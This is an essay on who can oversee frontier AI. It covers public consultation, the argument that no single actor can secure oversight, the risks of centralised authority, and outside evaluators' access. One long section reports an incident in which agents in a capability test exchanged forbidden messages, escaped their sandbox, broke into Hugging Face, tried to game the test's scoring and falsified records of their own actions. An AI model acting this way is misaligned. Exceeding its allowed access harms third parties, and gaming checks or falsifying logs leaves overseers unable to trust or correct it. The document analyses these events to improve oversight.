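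States have practical advantages, since they can pass laws, send inspectors and ban products, but they are much less satisfactory as representatives of humanity. By Hadshar's count, almost 6 billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, so a government's vote may reflect only what its rulers want. Voting by country also gives the 10,000 or so people of Tuvalu as much weight as India's 1.4 billion. If governments come to depend on AI companies for revenue, they may also grow less willing to speak for their citizens against those companies.

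A developer can also ask the public directly. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes an attempt by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. A constitution here is a written list of principles that a developer trains its model to follow. The researchers recruited about 1,000 American adults who roughly matched the country's population in age, gender, income and region. The participants used a website called Polis to propose principles and vote on one another's proposals. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of 34 each.

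The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, leaving out those that divided the main groups of opinion. They trained one model on the public's constitution and a similar one on Anthropic's. The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts and values. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias across nine social categories, such as age and disability, and did as well as the other on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness.

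This is good evidence that a developer can train a model on principles from the public without making it less capable. It is weaker evidence that the participants got the model they wanted, because a test of social bias does not measure that. The participants were also all Americans, and leaving out divisive statements avoided the questions that people most need a fair way to decide.

The participants also had no power over Anthropic. The company later added a principle on disability rights from this research to the constitution of its Claude 3 models, but it was free to ignore the research entirely. Acme could consult every adult on Earth once a year and still do what it wanted. Consultation becomes a form of oversight only if the company must follow the result, or at least justify departing from it to somebody who can overrule the company.

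### Whether humanity can oversee anything

The idea of humanity overseeing AI may seem odd, because an overseer has to learn things, judge them and act, and humanity does none of these as a single body. It has no common mind and no agreed way of making decisions. Even in a democracy, a majority of voters who wanted a particular company to shut down a data centre could not reliably force it to, and certainly not quickly. If human control of AI requires humanity to act as a single body, people have never had that control and so cannot lose it.

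People who never act together can have institutions that act for them. Airline passengers don't vote on whether an aircraft is safe, and most could not judge its safety, so a regulator does it for them. In a well-governed country, the regulator must give reasons for its decisions, courts can overturn them, and voters can replace the politicians who appoint its head. Although the passengers are not an agent, the regulator is one, and these checks make it answerable to them.

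Humanity can oversee AI systems without everyone taking part in running them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people might keep control of the things they care about even without direct control over AI systems. For example, a passenger can have a good deal of influence over whether she arrives alive without touching the controls.

On this view, humanity oversees Acme if everyone whom Acme puts at serious risk has an institution that can find out what the company is doing and correct it, and has some real means of holding that institution to account. Such oversight is a matter of degree, and no technology has ever fully met the standard. Aviation comes closer than AI partly because a country can refuse to let an aircraft land. A country can also ban Acme's product, but the ban will not protect its people from a pathogen that someone abroad used the product to design.

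## The argument that no single actor can secure oversight

The governments and companies that signed the Paris Declaration in November 2026 agreed that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier models alone. The text published by Government.nl contains no argument for this claim. Later that month, Alexandr Wang of Meta, which had not signed, similarly wrote that a good future "likely involves the whole industry" leaving its present path, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports.

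The claim that nobody can manage the risks alone is convenient for the people who make it, since it means nobody is solely to blame when something goes wrong. It therefore needs more support than a list of signatures. The argument below is a reconstruction, and the signatories did not put it in these terms.

1. Overseeing frontier AI on humanity's behalf takes six capacities: access to information, the competence to judge it, the power to stop a developer or a system, jurisdiction over everyone who could cause the harm, independence from those overseen, and a claim to act for the people affected.
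2. No existing actor has all six.
3. No actor can make up what it lacks by itself, because its rivals stay outside its reach.
4. An actor that did gather all six would have no overseer.
5. So if humanity is to have oversight, several actors must share these capacities and coordinate their use.

Premises 2 and 3 describe the present, so someone could accept both and still propose creating a new authority with all six capacities. Premise 4 is meant to rule that out, but it does so only if an overseer whom nobody can correct is unacceptable, as the example of the dictator with an obedient AI system suggested.

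Time, one of the conditions for a society's oversight, is not on this list because it depends more on how early an overseer acts than on who the overseer is.

### Whether oversight needs all six

Few people would dispute that oversight requires access, competence and the power to stop an AI system. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September that nobody can govern a technology they do not understand. Gabriela Ramos, a former chief of staff at the OECD, quotes him in an October 2026 essay for IPS Journal. She points out that the few existing AI ministries cannot investigate or penalise companies, so understanding the technology would not be enough for them to govern it.

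Jurisdiction over everyone is harder to defend, because partial oversight can still do a lot of good. Suppose that ten developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that oversight cuts a developer's chance to 0.1%. These figures are invented. The chance that at least one of the ten causes a catastrophe in a year is then:

- 1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6% if nobody oversees any of them
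- 1 − (0.999^8 × 0.99^2) ≈ 2.8% if an overseer reaches eight of them
- 1 − 0.999^10 ≈ 1.0% if an overseer reaches all ten.

Overseeing eight of the ten developers achieves about four-fifths of the risk reduction that worldwide oversight would. But the other two account for most of the remaining risk, which is 2.8% a year, or about a 50% chance of a catastrophe within 25 years. Overseeing all ten would lower that chance to 22%. Premise 1 is therefore too strong if it means that anything less than worldwide jurisdiction is useless, but reasonable if it means that even one developer beyond the overseer's reach can leave too much risk.

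Independent oversight is necessary even if some developers are conscientious. A careful company may judge its own models well, but outsiders cannot distinguish it from a careless one that publishes the same assurances. It is also difficult for overseers to be both independent and expert. In a Just Security essay written before the EU had finished its AI Act, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman notes that around 70% of new AI PhDs were going into industry, compared with about 20% two decades earlier. An overseer that wants expert staff therefore has to recruit many of them from the companies it oversees.

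The requirement that an overseer have a claim to act for those affected is more moral than practical. A body with the other five capacities might prevent a catastrophe even if nobody had authorised it, so someone who cares only about survival can drop this part of premise 1. The argument includes it because a competent guardian whom nobody chose, like the kind dictator, would not let humanity correct the makers of AI.

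### Who has which capacity

The table rates six kinds of actor. A developer's home government is the government of the country where the developer is based, usually the United States or China. The ratings are judgements, and the next two sections check the ratings for developers, evaluators and home governments against the record.

| Actor | Access | Competence | Power to stop | Jurisdiction | Independence | Claim to act for those affected |
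|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Strong: it runs the training and keeps the records | Strong: its staff built the model | Strong, until somebody copies the weights | None over its rivals | None: it would judge itself | Weak: it answers mainly to its owners |
| Independent evaluator | Partial: the developer decides what it may see | Strong, though its tests are falling behind | None: it can only report | None: it works by agreement | Partial: it needs the developer's consent | Weak: nobody elected it |
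| Home government | Partial: it can pass laws that compel disclosure | Partial: most specialists work in industry | Strong at home | Partial: its laws have limited force abroad | Partial: it wants the economic and military benefits | Partial: at best it answers to its own citizens |
| Other governments | Weak: they depend on what others share | Varied: a few have testing institutes | Weak: they can ban a product but not its training abroad | Weak: most developers are elsewhere | Partial: they may depend on foreign models | Partial: each speaks for its own people at best |
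| International body | Weak: it relies on states and companies | Partial: the UN has a scientific panel | Weak: no international AI regulator exists | Potentially wide, if states agree | Partial: powerful members can obstruct it | Partial: it represents governments more than people |
| Public | Weak: people learn what others publish or leak | Weak: few can judge the evidence | Indirect, through votes, courts and boycotts | None of its own | Strong: most people have no stake in a developer | Strong: they are the people at risk |

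Developers are strong on access, competence and the power to stop a system, and the public has little of these. But developers have little or no independence or claim to act for those affected, which are the public's strengths. Neither has jurisdiction over every developer. Chesterman describes a similar pattern, the "tragedy of AI governance", in which the actors with the most leverage have the least interest in regulating AI, and vice versa. This happens because training a frontier model gives a company the records, the expertise and the ability to shut the model down, but also a large financial reason to keep going.

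The public has an interest in oversight but lacks the leverage to secure it. Townhall's opinion piece *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) cites a September poll in which most American respondents wanted an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It does not name the pollster. Even if the result is accurate, the respondents had no way to order a halt.

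Governments of countries without a frontier developer are not much better placed. According to the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025), a note for "mid-sized economies" co-written by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio says that countries without their own advanced models or the hardware to train them must choose between "dependence and weakness". An international body could represent more of these countries, but Chesterman observes that such bodies are badly suited to direct participation by companies and often oppose it. He sees two options, giving the companies a seat or breaking them up.

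A government has held more of these capacities before. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* argues that the US government started and ran the project that built the atomic bomb, and understood the science. Someone who sees a dangerous mess in the table might want a government, or a larger body, to take charge again.

### The case for one strong authority

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most general case for a strong central authority. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Atomic bombs turned out to need material that is hard to produce. If glass, metal and a battery had been enough, Bostrom thinks many cities would have been destroyed before anyone could stop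 it.

His hypothesis is that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
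- No reliable mechanism solves the gravest problems of coordination between states.
- People and states have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this last group, or more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Threats of punishment would not deter them. If each could destroy a city with ordinary materials, the police would have to catch practically all of them beforehand. He imagines a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers review what it finds. At $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1% of world GDP.

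Good policing in most countries would not be enough. If one malicious act could start an epidemic that kills billions, a single state that refuses to monitor its laboratories would put everyone at risk. Bostrom concludes that the world would need an institution able to compel every state to cooperate. Under his hypothesis, this could even be one dominant superpower that imposes its will in an emergency.

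He also thinks it would be rash to wait until the danger is obvious. States negotiate slowly and a surveillance system takes years to build, but a black ball might leave only days to respond.

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, and he does not say whether, on balance, the world should build such an authority. He includes AI among the technologies that might one day give states a strong incentive to strike first, but his argument covers dangerous technologies in general.

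Other proposals would concentrate both the development and the policing of AI. Many of them concern artificial general intelligence (AGI). William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. In 2024 a US commission on economic and security relations with China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argues for government control from the opposite political direction, because he does not trust wealthy owners with what he considers a weapon of mass destruction.

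Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines a safety argument for such a project. A single Western project would have no Western competitors to race, and pooling Western chips might put it further ahead of China. A project with a long lead has time to stop and check its work, and MacAskill thinks that even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable. Even *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided warning about centralised power, concedes that dispersed development may make it harder to coordinate on high safety standards.

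The lead may not materialise, though. Forethought's researchers suggest that China might respond by pooling its resources and trying harder to steal the project's weights. A large government project might also be slow and bureaucratic. And a government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause when a pause mattered most.

The national project would also have to become the only one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that success would probably mean absorbing friendly projects and blocking hostile ones. An American president's power to nationalise companies does not extend to Chinese ones, so the project would still face the difficulty in premise 3.

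### Error, abuse and lock-in

If an authority did gather all six capacities, nobody would oversee it (premise 4). It could make honest mistakes, abuse its power, or leave in place an arrangement that nobody could later change.

When several actors share oversight, the risk of error depends on how they divide the work. Suppose each overseer wrongly approves a dangerous model 10% of the time, independently of the others.

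| Arrangement | Chance that a dangerous model gets approval |
|---|---|
| One overseer decides for the whole world | 10% |
| Three overseers examine the same model, and any of them can block it | 0.1³ = 0.1% |
| Three countries have an overseer each, and the developer needs approval from only one | 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% |

Dividing authority by territory is worse than having one authority, because a developer can go wherever the rules are weakest. Bostrom makes a good argument against that kind of division, but giving several overseers a veto over the same decision is much safer than relying on one.

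Giving every overseer a veto would also block more safe models. If three overseers each wrongly reject 10% of safe models, and their errors are independent, together they would block about 27%. The assumption of independence is also optimistic, since overseers who all rely on the same evaluator's tests would probably miss the same dangers.

Abuse is easier when fewer outsiders can detect it. Forethought's researchers point out that a single project would leave fewer people with the expertise and incentive to expose malpractice, and that without competitors, secret loyalties would be easier to hide in a system. A central authority over computing power would carry similar risks. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that companies might capture such an authority for their own ends, that governments have used centralised power to suppress dissent, and that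 attackers might take control of a remote kill switch.

Lock-in means that a bad arrangement lasts because nobody is left who could replace it. Bostrom himself describes a world government as a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or interest group captured that government, it might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live. *AGI and World Government*, another Forethought paper, reaches a similar conclusion about a single project. If AI progress became fast enough, the first project to build AGI might decide what happened to the world, and it could choose whether to share its power.

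A powerful institution can discourage alternatives without abusing anyone, and the strength that makes it effective also makes its mistakes hard to correct. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) gives the example of the World Trade Organization, whose rules are so formidable that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. The paper also counts political power as an advantage of centralisation, and contrasts the WTO with the UN's Internet Governance Forum, which has no mandate even to consolidate principles.

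A defender of strong authority can object that premise 4 proves too much, since a democratic state has overwhelming force within its borders, yet courts can overrule its ministers and voters can dismiss them. These checks work because judges, voters, journalists and soldiers are separate from the ministers and can refuse to go along with them. Premise 4 is therefore most convincing about an authority that could also ignore or replace the people who check it.

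Some proposals try to prevent that with checks inside the authority. Bostrom suggests a surveillance system that could operate only with permission from several independent parties and would show each official only what she legitimately needs. MacAskill's international project would have nine founding countries. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough for most decisions, but deploying a model or releasing its weights would take two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders. Leaders of all nine countries would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If the necessary encryption proved feasible, each country would hold part of the model's weights, and combining the parts would require six founders.

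Although this project looks like a single actor from outside, several governments would hold each other in check within it, so MacAskill's plan responds to the worry behind premise 4. It also improves on written rules, because a missing part of an encrypted file is harder to ignore than a clause in a treaty. But MacAskill admits that the choice of founders is unjust to most of the world's population. The project's members would have to ban frontier training outside it, and countries that kept training frontier models would lose access to AI-related trade.

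The remaining disagreement is about the size of the risks. Bostrom thinks some added danger of totalitarianism might be worth accepting to protect civilisation, and that a careful system built in calm times could forestall a worse one built in a panic. Forethought's researchers tentatively judge that centralising Western AI development would do more harm than good, mainly because it concentrates power, but they stress their uncertainty. Nobody has reliable probabilities for either danger. Until someone does, an arrangement that others can still correct has an advantage over a permanent one, because people can tighten it later if the danger proves greater than they thought.

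### When everyone is in charge

Dividing responsibility also has a well-known danger, which Ramos sums up with an old saying, "when everyone is in charge, no one is". She watched the Security Council discuss AI in September and heard many members say that the Council's work should not encroach on that of other UN agencies.

Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) observes that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. People usually blame whoever is at the top, or the whole group. Thompson thinks both responses distort what responsibility is. He would ask whether each official helped cause the outcome and whether she acted of her own will.

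Suppose that a model helps somebody to start an epidemic. The developer had sent it to an evaluator, the regulator relied on the evaluator's report, and a foreign government relied on the regulator. Braham and van Hees distinguish two things that may have happened:

- **Fragmented responsibility:** different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. The evaluator knew that it had not tested for biological dangers and kept quiet, and the regulator forgot to ask.
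- **A responsibility void:** nobody is responsible. Everyone had good reason to believe that somebody else had done the biological tests.

When responsibility for a failure is fragmented, a court could still hold the evaluator and the regulator accountable for their parts. A responsibility void is worse, because no one did anything wrong and no one has a reason to act differently next time.

This objection supports a single authority less than it seems to, because Thompson was writing about officials within one state, and a world AI agency would have many officials too. Nobody outside the agency would have the power to find out which of them had failed.

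A better answer is to divide the duties and name who holds each one. The Paris signatories partly did this by giving developers and national authorities different roles. But "models should undergo independent testing" still lets everyone assume that somebody else will arrange it. A stricter rule would name the evaluator that must run the biological tests, and forbid the developer to release the model until the regulator had received the evaluator's report. If nobody ran the tests, the developer would not be allowed to release the model.

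Ramos similarly wants governments to decide first what an international AI body has to do, then give it the staff and money to do it. Her precedents are the International Energy Agency, which governments created quickly after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force, which they set up in 1989 to combat money laundering. She acknowledges a practical obstacle, which is that most countries have no official for AI comparable to a bank supervisor. International cooperation among bank supervisors works because each country can send someone with roughly the same job.

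### Whether the actors will coordinate

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that nobody can secure oversight alone, not that the actors needed to secure it will cooperate.

The Paris meeting is a reason for caution. The US Treasury secretary attended, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), but the United States did not sign. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency announced neither a timetable nor penalties. A signatory that does nothing therefore faces little more than embarrassment.

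Fear of a shared catastrophe does not guarantee cooperation. Bostrom's example is the Cold War, when both superpowers knew they might be annihilated and still achieved only limited disarmament over several decades. Chesterman would like an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but he notes that governments negotiated that agency while still feeling the effects of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. AI had produced no comparable shock when he wrote. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in 2026 has since alarmed many governments, though it was far less destructive than the bombings.

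Ramos's precedents suggest that governments can act quickly after a crisis. But if the first real crisis is an engineered epidemic, the institutions they set up in response would be too late to help its victims.

Someone who accepts the argument but expects coordination to fail has only bad options. People could live with frontier models that nobody adequately oversees, or submit to a single authority and hope that it stays benign. They could also decide not to build the most dangerous models, but that takes coordination too, because if one country held back, a rival could still build them.

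## What developers and their evaluators can do

A developer is in the best position to notice that its model is misbehaving and to act, because it has the records, the expert staff and the power to halt its own work. OpenAI used all three in July 2026 after discovering that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but it made that discovery a week after the attack had ended.

### The attack on Hugging Face

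The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and it ran the test in an environment supposed to be sealed off from the internet. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the attack. Many agents kept going and looked for ways to cheat.

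The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What the companies knew and did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission during training | A team at OpenAI noticed some of this |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network during a test | An alert went off, and OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
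| 4–7 July | Overloaded an internal service until it failed | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the service, repaired it and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI did not detect this |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code | OpenAI did not detect this either |
| 16–17 July | Continued to attack OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI got in touch as a customer worried about its data |
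| 19–21 July | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI received an alert, linked its agents to Hugging Face the next day and went public the day after |

Hugging Face caught the attack first and, according to the blogger Dubach, cut off the agents' access on 13 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had notified law enforcement by the time of its announcement. But it could not tell whose model was responsible. OpenAI had records that could have identified the model, but did not yet know that anyone was trying to. The two companies linked the break-in to OpenAI's agents when OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in.

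OpenAI's alert on 19 July did not depend on the announcement, so the company would probably have found out in any case. But about eight weeks earlier, its own staff had first seen agents communicating and using the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the failure in early July did not know about the messages or understand their importance. The information and the power to stop the tests were therefore in different parts of the company. OpenAI also had software for monitoring the agents' written reasoning but had not turned it on for these tests.

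Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it acted faster than any outsider could have. It began stopping the tests almost at once, and by 23 July it had shut down all known work with the family of models mainly responsible. Six days later it shut down a version it had overlooked. It has since written clearer rules about who can stop a run. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

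That rule would have been very useful in June. It is harder for outsiders to know whether staff will follow it when a pause would delay an important model. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These claims come from a lawsuit that the state filed in November, and neither they nor OpenAI's own account is neutral.

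### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI also let in three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found and the terms they worked under.

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been looking for clues about how the test's scoring software worked, so they could get it to pass them on impossible tasks. They had already worked out how to produce the required answers, but they assumed the software would also check how they had got them. It did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores. The agents had also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions,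 and about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained small falsifications. Investigators who rely on such records need another way to check them.

OpenAI decided what the researchers could investigate, and excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to its own systems, and its investigation and planned fixes. The researchers could therefore explain a good deal about why the agents attacked, but not why the company took so long to notice, which matters at least as much for oversight.

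The researchers also had little time. OpenAI first invited them for two days, then twice more, for a total of six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts, all extremely long. If the three had each read for ten hours a day, they would have had about eight minutes per transcript and no time for the messages. They gave much of the reading to AI agents, whose work Greenblatt later called "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand" (quoted in Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

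Without the extra visits, the researchers would have left after two days and misunderstood who was coordinating the agents. They had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. Only on their third visit did they learn that it was the name of an agent, and usually meant one that had organised hundreds of others. On that visit OpenAI also gave them a fuller set of transcripts, because they had pointed out gaps in the earlier set.

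METR took no payment from OpenAI, though the researchers used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The researchers write that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money can still depend on its goodwill. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR needs good relations with developers, and that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions.

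Mother Jones is much harsher about the investigation. Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it has a conflict of interest, but the researchers themselves disclosed most of the limits it complains about.

### What an outside evaluator needs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as rigorous checking of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is an audit of a system within a fixed period, and the highest is continuous checking that would work even if somebody were trying to deceive the auditor. Even the best current AI assessments lack features that are standard in other industries, such as extensive use of non-public information.

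Evaluators also need to start early. Until recently, they often tested only the finished model, shortly before its public release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, points out that this could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so it might never have been tested this way. The paper adds that danger can depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model. An evaluator with access only to the model could not have discovered that OpenAI's monitors were switched off.

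To investigate an incident, METR wants outsiders to be able to search a model's training data for similar behaviour. Removing parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changes would also help, according to The Decoder. This test would show much more about the cause than reading transcripts, but it takes a great deal of the developer's computing power. Existing rules leave developers room to refuse such requests. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, and they propose a common way to describe different levels of access.

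More than 100 experts signed an open letter in September with minimum conditions for placing evaluators inside companies. Human Resources Director's *Global AI governance body needed to address growing risks, expert says* (2026) summarises them. The evaluators should:

- be meaningfully independent of the company
- have access equal to that of its senior employees
- keep full editorial control over what they publish
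- accept no payment that depends on what they find
- have protection from retaliation.

The payment condition is perhaps the easiest to meet. METR announced in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, so a well-known evaluator can operate on a fairly large scale without selling favourable reports. Access and editorial control are harder to secure because only the developer can grant them.

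### What the companies have set up

In September Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators, as the first step in his plan to slow the development of frontier models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same and spoke of "employee-like access". The two companies have since acted quite differently.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving such access to a METR team. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about risks, incidents or its practices. It can require redactions on narrow grounds, but METR can publicly object to these without revealing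 the redacted material.

Other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, with METR in the top tier. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information than those in the lowest and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they can challenge.

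Even METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears that evaluators who also work with its rivals might leak the architecture, though it says it generally tries to share such details when there is a strong enough reason. That fear is reasonable, but architecture can be important to safety. For example, an evaluator would want to know whether a model has a design like the one reported for GPT-6 Astra before relying on the model's written reasoning.

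OpenAI announced its own arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. It chose four organisations, and thezvi quotes their terms at length in the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
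| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for success | METR sets its own priorities within that run, but wanted a broader survey |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

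Evaluators can do useful work by checking a developer's tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, for example, describes a check on whether OpenAI's tests can detect deception and manipulation. Without such a check, a developer might take a good score on a poor test as proof that its model is safe.

But this access is much more limited than an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to staff. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

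Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the agreement. Such a disclosure at least lets readers know that something is missing, though they cannot tell whether it is a trade secret or a serious safety failure.

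Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired see the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two of the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it fired the three for improperly sharing information in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, remaining staff may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

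OpenAI replies that nobody has yet agreed on standards for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. That may happen, and the first visit to OpenAI in July did grow from two days to six. But thezvi objects that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The July investigation had much the same gap, and most of the warning signs got lost in the company's own practices.

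Even Anthropic's more generous scheme is small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer because they would spend most of their capacity keeping up with its documents. His employer sells security services, so he has some interest in more auditing, but the six days at OpenAI suggest he is right about the volume of documents.

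### From promises to duties

Amodei and Altman made their September pledges voluntarily, and either company could break its promise. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence adds political pressure. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). In its December statement, the White House gave the companies until the end of that month to hire the auditor.

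Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). A company that misses the deadline may be embarrassed, but nobody can fine it under the accord. The accord has still had some effect, since ITPro reports that OpenAI presents its new assessments partly as a way to meet its commitments under it. The accord's promise is also weaker than Altman's, because a company can hire an auditor without treating her like an employee.

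Illinois has adopted a requirement that developers be audited, and California has adopted a registry of auditors. A requirement makes it harder for a developer to end an audit arrangement because it dislikes the findings, and a registry could help a state exclude auditors who lack competence or independence. Neither measure helps much if the developer can still choose the most lenient auditor available.

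Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in 2026 to work on broader questions about AI and its governance. He and his team propose a partnership between companies and the state that would set safety standards for the industry. Common standards would make it harder for each developer to define employee-like access for itself. But Ramos objects in Arab News that AI companies would have too much influence over how the body is run, funded and organised. Her objection would be weaker if the companies provided money and expertise but had no say in choosing the auditors.

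### Who chooses the auditor

The best evidence on this point comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required factories that might pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution could expect to lose the customer.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. They worked with the state regulator and 473 plants, and divided the plants at random into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other:

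- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random
- a central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee
- other technicians went back to some of the plants and repeated the measurements
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, a common form of air pollution, when 59% actually did. Many readings fell just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors were making them up. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much plants differ from one another), and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions.

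The experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to who chooses and pays them, because the researchers chose at random which plants got the new system. It does not show how much each change contributed, since they introduced several together. Randomly assigning auditors to plants, for example, might have achieved little without the repeated measurements.

Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who reviews them. METR declined OpenAI's money, and nobody has shown that any AI evaluator falsifies results as Gujarat's auditors did. But an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has some of the same incentive to judge the company leniently. A public body could remove much of that incentive by assigning evaluators and paying them from a fund that all developers must contribute to.

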